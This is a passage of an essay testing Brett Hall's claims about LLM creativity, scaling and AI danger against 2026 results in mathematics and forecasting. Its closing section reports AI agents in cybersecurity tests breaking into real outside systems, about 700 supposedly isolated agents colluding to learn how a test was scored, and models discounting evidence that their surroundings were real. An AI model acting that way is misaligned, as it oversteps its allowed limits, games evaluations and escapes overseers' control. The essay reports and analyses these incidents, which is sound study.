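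Popper's logical point holds for neural networks. The numbers 2, 4, 6 might continue with 8, by the rule 2n, or with 14, by the rule 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3). Both rules fit the data perfectly, so the data alone cannot determine which is right. A network that answers 8 must get its preference from its design and training. Researchers call this preference "inductive bias" and know that every learner needs one.

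In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the images in a training set random labels, and standard networks learned to reproduce the labels perfectly. The same networks, trained on the correct labels, classified new images well. Since they could also fit random labels, their ability to fit the training data could not by itself explain their success on new images.

Most researchers who call deep learning inductive mean only that it generalises from examples, which it plainly does. Pietsch, a philosopher of science, defends a richer notion called variational induction, in which an investigator varies the circumstances of a phenomenon and sees what changes. He traces it to Roger Bacon and John Stuart Mill. He also credits Donald Gillies with recognising in 1996 that machine learning had rehabilitated inductive methods.

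Gillies is also a counterexample to Hall's remark that almost nobody in AI thinks the philosophy of science is relevant, or at least a sign that people in the two fields have long talked to each other. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, discussed Popper at length and compared falsifiability with his own measure of how flexible a set of rules is, which is the largest number of points that the rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. For straight lines on a plane, that number is three. Any four points can be labelled as two groups that no line separates, and such a labelling refutes the conjecture that some line separates them.

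Hall's fellow Popperians Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, accept Popper's rejection of induction and argue that a general Darwinian theory of variation and selection explains AI systems better. Their argument supports Hall's claim about induction but challenges his claim that LLMs create nothing. If training works by trial and the elimination of error, then by Popper's account it produces knowledge. Hall would have to classify what training produces with the bombardier beetle, as knowledge without explanation, or argue that training is not trial and error because the software calculates from the data which way to adjust each parameter. The second argument would bring him closer to the inductivists he criticises.

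### Three papers on Bayesian inference

In January 2026 Hall returned to the question with an episode called "Does this research explain how LLMs work?" The episode was about three papers from December 2025 by Vishal Misra of Columbia University and colleagues, known together as the Bayesian Attention Trilogy. Misra's team had tested whether transformers, the type of network used in LLMs, update probabilities as Bayes' theorem requires. This is hard to check with ordinary text because nobody knows the correct probabilities, so the team invented tasks for which they could calculate them exactly.

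In one task, a secret code pairs each symbol with a different partner, and the network is given the pairs one at a time. With 20 symbols there are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible codes, far too many to memorise. After 12 pairs, eight partners remain, so the Bayesian answer for a new symbol is a probability of one in eight for each, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. In the other task, the network must track a randomly changing hidden state from noisy signals. Small transformers matched the correct uncertainty to within roughly a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of a bit. Networks of similar size without attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer use information from earlier tokens, had errors orders of magnitude larger.

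In the second paper, the team derived mathematically how ordinary training on prediction errors pushes a transformer towards this behaviour. In the third, they looked for the same internal pattern in real LLMs, including models from the Llama and Mistral families, and found that their internal representations lined up along an axis that tracked how uncertain the next token was. When they removed the axis from Pythia-410M, a small LLM, its Bayesian-like behaviour did not get correspondingly worse. They concluded that the axis reflects the model's uncertainty but is not the single place where the model computes it. So the answer to the question in Hall's title is partly yes for the small networks and much less so for LLMs.

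Hall spent the first half of the 82-minute episode on induction, Bayesianism and Popper before he reached the papers. These experiments do not refute his old objection to Bayesianism, that the formula cannot supply a new theory. The network learned to rule out codes very accurately, but Misra's team had decided in advance what counted as a code. An experiment whose right answer lay outside every possibility covered in training would test Hall's claim more directly.

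### The quantum gravity test

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed something close to that experiment on 24 September 2025, while in Berlin to collect an award from the publisher Axel Springer. TelecomLive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’* recounts that his host asked him about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by putting Deutsch on a video link from Oxford. Altman asked Deutsch whether it would convince him if a future GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would unite general relativity with quantum mechanics, and could say how it had done so and why it had chosen the problem. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch replied, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

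Hall discussed the exchange at RatFest under the heading "A new test for AGI from Sam Altman and David Deutsch?" The question mark is reasonable, because Altman and Deutsch seem to have agreed to different things. Most of the news reports treated the physics as the test, but Deutsch emphasised the story. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he said that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", and that we recognise people as general intelligences by telling their story. Deutsch had required less in February 2024, when a proof of the Riemann conjecture by an LLM would have been enough to show him wrong.

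The added condition is easy to fake. An LLM is trained on many scientists' memoirs, so it can write a convincing account of why a problem fascinated it. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

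People also misremember how they came by their ideas, and historians check Einstein's recollections against his surviving notebooks. Investigators could likewise check a model's account against its training records and the reasoning it generated at the time. If OpenAI had told GPT-8 to work on quantum gravity, the records would show it. That instruction may not disqualify the theory, though, since Deutsch calls Newton's solution creative even though Bernoulli set the problem.

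### Danger without personhood

Hall offered the RatFest talk as a supplement to his 2025 interview on Doom Debates, a show whose host, Liron Shapira, expects AI to cause human extinction. In the talk, Hall argued that people who predict doom have misunderstood where new explanations come from. Shapira (2026), in *Will AI actually destroy humanity*, instead began with three claims: godlike superintelligence is coming soon, people will fail to align the first such systems with human interests, and even aligned systems would lead to a lethal equilibrium. None of these claims requires the system to be a person in Deutsch's sense, because a system can be dangerous without being one.

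This is the most serious problem for Hall's case against the warnings, and Deutsch's own theory provides an example. A virus cannot explain or want anything, but evolution has given it knowledge of how to get into human cells, and the influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions of people. Hall's best answer is that people can explain a virus, which has no such understanding of them, so they eventually make a vaccine. The same should hold for any machine that is not a person. But people may find a defense too late, and a capable AI agent, unlike a virus, can read what they write about stopping it.

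Deutsch's followers also make claims about machines that are people. The forum post argues that a mind able to surpass us intellectually should also surpass us morally, and that anyone who confines such a mind is inviting a rebellion. The first claim is doubtful even for human beings. Eight of the fifteen officials at the Wannsee Conference, where the Nazi state coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, had doctorates. Neither claim covers Agent-4, which AI 2027 describes as a system whose drives are left over from training and which treats honesty as an annoying constraint. Denying that such a system would be AGI would not reduce the danger, unless Hall can also show that a system unable to create explanations could never plan well enough to do great harm.

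In December 2025 he released "OK Doomer!", a half-hour talk he had given to trainee surgeons in Sydney who were learning about AI in their field. He described it as, in a sense, a summary of many of his recent points about AI and the pessimism around it. He and Deutsch use "optimism" to mean the principle in *The Beginning of Infinity* that "All evils are caused by insufficient knowledge". On this view, people can solve any problem if they learn how, unless the laws of physics rule out a solution. Surgeons know from their work that a disease may be curable and still kill everyone who catches it before somebody finds the cure. Deutsch agrees that nothing guarantees the knowledge will arrive in time. This optimism is therefore a good reason to work on the dangers of AI, but not evidence that those dangers are small.

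## 2026: his claims compared with what the models did

The available record of Hall's views ends on 4 May 2026 with episode 262 of ToKCast, which is mostly about Richard Dawkins's account of the selfish gene. The results that matter most for his view of LLMs came between then and late November. He may have responded to them somewhere, but readers have to infer his response from what he said earlier.

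### The claim that LLMs do not create

In January 2024 Hall said that ChatGPT lacked what a person has, including creativity. In his notes to a ToKCast episode the next month, he described "mathematics as a creative enterprise". By his standard, solving hard open problems in mathematics should take something LLMs don't have.

LLMs began solving research-level mathematics problems in 2026. In February the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have their models answer ten questions that mathematicians had chosen as unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In July a model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, according to Fortune (2026). On 6 October OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 problems it had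 given to an unreleased model. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most solved in any earlier year was four.

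Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports 78 in 372, or 21 per cent, for OpenAI's October release. A long run of counterexamples would fit Hall's view fairly well, because someone can find one by trying case after case, much as evolution found the bombardier beetle's spray. But most of the other AI results are general arguments, and nobody can prove a statement about infinitely many cases by trying them in turn.

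### One proof in detail

The proof of VP ≠ VNP shows what such an argument has to do. The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products. Each product multiplies one number from each row, with no two from the same column, and the sum includes every possible choice. The determinant is the same sum with half of the products subtracted instead of added. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc.

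The minus signs make the determinant easy to compute. When two rows are equal, its products cancel in pairs and it is zero. So subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged. Repeating this can turn every entry below the diagonal into zero, which leaves only one product to compute. For a 30-by-30 table this takes about 30³/3 = 9,000 multiplications, although the full sum has 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³², products. This shortcut doesn't work for the permanent, because equal rows don't make it zero (the rows a, b and a, b give 2ab). The best known methods for the permanent take roughly n × 2ⁿ steps, which is 32 billion for n = 30 and more than doubles with each extra row.

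Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that there is no fast method for computing the permanent of a table of numbers. VP is roughly the class of formulas that can be computed by addition and multiplication in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the table's size. VNP also includes formulas that add up exponentially many easy cases, as the permanent does. Valiant showed that the permanent is as hard as anything in VNP, so the two classes differ if it has no fast method. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) calls this conjecture the version of P ≠ NP for a world with only addition and multiplication. Proving it would not settle P versus NP, because ordinary computers can also manipulate the digits directly.

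A proof has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. For more than forty years, mathematicians could show only that an m-by-m permanent needs on the order of m² log m steps, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. For m = 30, that is a few thousand steps, while the best known methods take 32 billion.

On 23 November Anthropic released a 70-page proof that the number of steps outgrows every fixed power of m. Claude was its only named author, and 73,000 lines of code let the program Lean check every step of the proof. OpenAI released its own proof less than four hours later. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before.

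### Recombination and understanding

It is hard to see how a system that only rearranged existing proofs could have got so far beyond them, although "rearranging" is a vague word. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick, which replaces a curved space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. In October he found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he said, "could not be farther apart". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he calls those solutions "deeply creative". They put an old trick to new uses, as much human mathematics does. Deutsch accepts that architects create even when they combine old ideas, so Hall can't dismiss the solutions just because they use Sauer's trick.

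*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an August essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's site, made a narrower claim that holds up better than Hall's. It granted that choosing a direction and spotting an unexpected connection are forms of creativity, but argued that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. It is clear what would refute this claim, which is not true of Hall's. The essay came out before the autumn proofs, and Gur's comment suggests that one of them may already be a counterexample, though mathematicians may need a long time to decide. In a conversation about AI and mathematics, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown videos, discussed how checking a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. Riemann described curved spaces of any dimension in 1854, but their importance to physics became clear only in 1915, with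 Einstein's theory of gravity.

Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners raised a different objection in "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (September 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. This gives Hall less support than it seems to, because the medallists were defending mathematicians' understanding, and a proof that nobody has read may still contain an explanation. Their worry is still reasonable, since one mathematician noted in November, in *Blog posts from 2026* (2026), that most colleagues were in no rush to read OpenAI's papers.

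The counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 problem in geometry, that OpenAI published in May is more direct evidence. The Decoder reported that human researchers had adapted the core of the proof within a week to disprove another major conjecture. Deutsch uses the word "reach" for an explanation's ability to solve problems it was not made for. By contrast, the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem relied on a computer to check nearly two thousand configurations, and mathematicians complained that it taught them little. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) expected people to find many more uses for the "clever new ideas" in the October papers once they understood them.

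Hall could answer that people did the explaining. Engineers have learned from birds' wings, which evolution produced without any explanation of how they work. This is a good reply if the only evidence is reuse. It works less well for the VP ≠ VNP proof, because Claude also wrote the paper, which, unlike a wing, includes a reason for each step.

Biology offers a weaker case. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. CNN's "Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy" (October 2026) quoted Mario Rodríguez Mestre, formerly a doctoral researcher in Copenhagen, who called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his colleagues there had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate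 copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. Even if Anthropic is right on every point, the agents had found something new without explaining it, as Hall would expect, and in early October nobody yet knew what the system does.

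### Whether anything could refute Hall

Deutsch predicted in 2024 that LLMs would prove neither the Riemann conjecture nor anything like it. The second part was wrong, since VP ≠ VNP is a problem of comparable standing and its proof has no human author. Whether the Riemann proof also counts against him depends on how much of the idea came from Alpöge. None of these results meets the condition Deutsch added in 2025, that the system should have its own story of why it chose the problem. For example, OpenAI's staff chose the 4,000 problems.

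Hall never adopted Deutsch's test. *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, by Franceschelli and Musolesi, distinguishes a functionalist view, which judges creativity by its products, from an ontological view, which looks at the process behind them. Hall's view is ontological, so he can accept every proof and still deny that creativity produced it.

*The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense*, an essay by one of Hall's viewers, argues that the framework is impossible to refute. The dispute began with a video early in 2026 in which Hall criticised the biologist Michael Levin, who puts clocks, cells and people on one spectrum of "persuadability". The viewer agreed with Hall that a term covering everything rules out nothing, but thought Hall had made the same mistake in reverse. Hall said in the video that "Only human beings have explanatory creativity" but offered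 no way to recognise it in anything else, so if a machine produces what looks like an explanation, a defender can always call it mimicry.

Hall replied in the comments that he had not meant to limit universal explainers to humans, and that falsifiability is for science: "it's a grave error to demand it in morality or philosophy." He added that the requirement for scientific theories to be falsifiable is not itself falsifiable. Popper would have agreed, since he thought people could judge an irrefutable philosophical theory by asking whether it solves its problem, and does so better than its rivals.

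The viewer answered that a claim about what physical systems can do is empirical, whatever anyone calls it. That is true at least of Hall's claim that LLMs create nothing. The essay's claim that Deutsch has never named anything that would count against him goes too far, because he named the Riemann conjecture. Its proposed replacement test, whether a system regenerates the conditions for its own existence, would not help much. A bacterium passes that test and a theorem-proving model fails it, so it measures something other than the ability to explain.

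Hall prefers to judge positions by argument, and his own has become weaker even by that standard. In 2024, the claim that "LLMs only recombine text" explained what chatbots did and failed to do. To keep that claim now, he has to add that a machine needs no creativity to produce a new proof of a famous conjecture with a technique other people can reuse. He would then need to explain why a person needs creativity to produce the same proof.

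### The claim that scaling will not produce AGI

Models have kept improving on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In "The Epoch Brief" of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record and above the earlier trend. This is progress towards AGI if AGI is defined by performance, but the index does not show how much of it came from scaling.

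Data on pretraining, a model's first stage of training, are more informative. In "Perplexity and Intelligence" (November 2026), OpenAI reported how well successive base models predicted the company's own code. METR calculated in "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" (November 2026) that the loss (prediction error) had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

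Scaling alone could hardly have produced that gain. The usual scaling law is L = E + A/C^α, where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A and α are constants. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks the removable part, L − E, by the same percentage. If computing power had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow 4⁷-fold, or about 16,000-fold, a year to make that part shrink seven times as fast. Nobody has built anything like that many chips, so better methods or data must account for most of the gain.

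On a narrow reading, this supports Hall. A panellist at the World Science Festival similarly argued that most recent progress had come from the "harness" of ordinary software around the models. However, Leech and colleagues estimated that each October result used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000, which rules out a swarm of thousands of agents. Few people now defend scaling alone, and Hall's larger claim is that this line of research, which includes better training methods for LLMs, does not lead to a program that explains. A clean test of scaling would be to train models of several sizes in the same way and check whether only the larger ones produced new explanations. Released models can't provide this test because laboratories change size, data, training and tools together.

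Ravikant argued for scaling in 2024 without believing in it, but has since moved some way towards it. In Naval Podcast's *A Motorcycle for the Mind* (2026), recorded in February, he saw "some evidence that these AIs actually learn" and do not merely memorise. By June, in Naval Podcast's *The AI Industrial Revolution* (2026), he saw no obvious end to improvement in "verifiable domains and solved problems", but thought unsolved problems still needed a person working closely with the model. OpenAI released its 372 results four months later.

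In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also emphasise verification, describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be checked and its performance on open-ended ones. Hall could fairly say that the checker supplies the criticism that a mind would supply for itself. But his theory predicts more than a gap in performance, because if explanatory universality has no partial versions, LLMs should produce no new explanations at all, in mathematics or anywhere else. Kapoor and his co-authors don't draw that conclusion, and they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

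### The claim that warnings of danger are hype

Forecasts of AGI did change with fashion while Hall was criticising them. Wiblin said in January 2026 that short timelines became widespread in the field early in 2025, after the first reasoning models came out, but that by the end of the year people expected AGI later than they had before those models appeared.

AI 2027 has a mixed record so far. It predicted that in early 2026 AI would be speeding up algorithmic progress at the leading company in its scenario by 50 per cent. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up that October, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of its code changes, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet". OpenAI's loss data suggest some acceleration there, but don't show how much of it was due to AI.

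The forecast for coding is still open, and the superhuman coder it predicts is not due until March 2027. By December 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If the time horizon at 80 per cent reliability had doubled every four months, it would have reached about 9.5 hours by then. If each doubling had taken 10 per cent less time than the last, it would have reached about 34 hours. "Often" is too vague for us to tell which projection is closer.

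AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, before the point in AI 2027 (January 2027) when safety staff conclude that a model could plan and carry out such break-ins on its own. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration" (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026). Its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. Meta and Google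 confirmed similar incidents.

In Hall's defence, people had set these agents to hack and had made the mistakes that let them reach real targets. The agents were not rebelling as a person might, and the incidents do not come close to showing that AI will kill everyone. But nobody at these companies wanted the break-ins, so the break-ins don't fit Ravikant's statement in February that he worried about "unaligned humans with AI" and not about unaligned AI. The agents needed skill, persistence and a goal that affected their behaviour more than the limits people had set. They did not need to be AGI in Hall's sense, so Shapira's warnings do not depend on machines being persons.

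Hall's best argument for optimism was that people can explain a machine that cannot explain them. People did this to some extent here. By August, METR had worked out much of what the OpenAI agents were doing, although the agents had already broken in by then.
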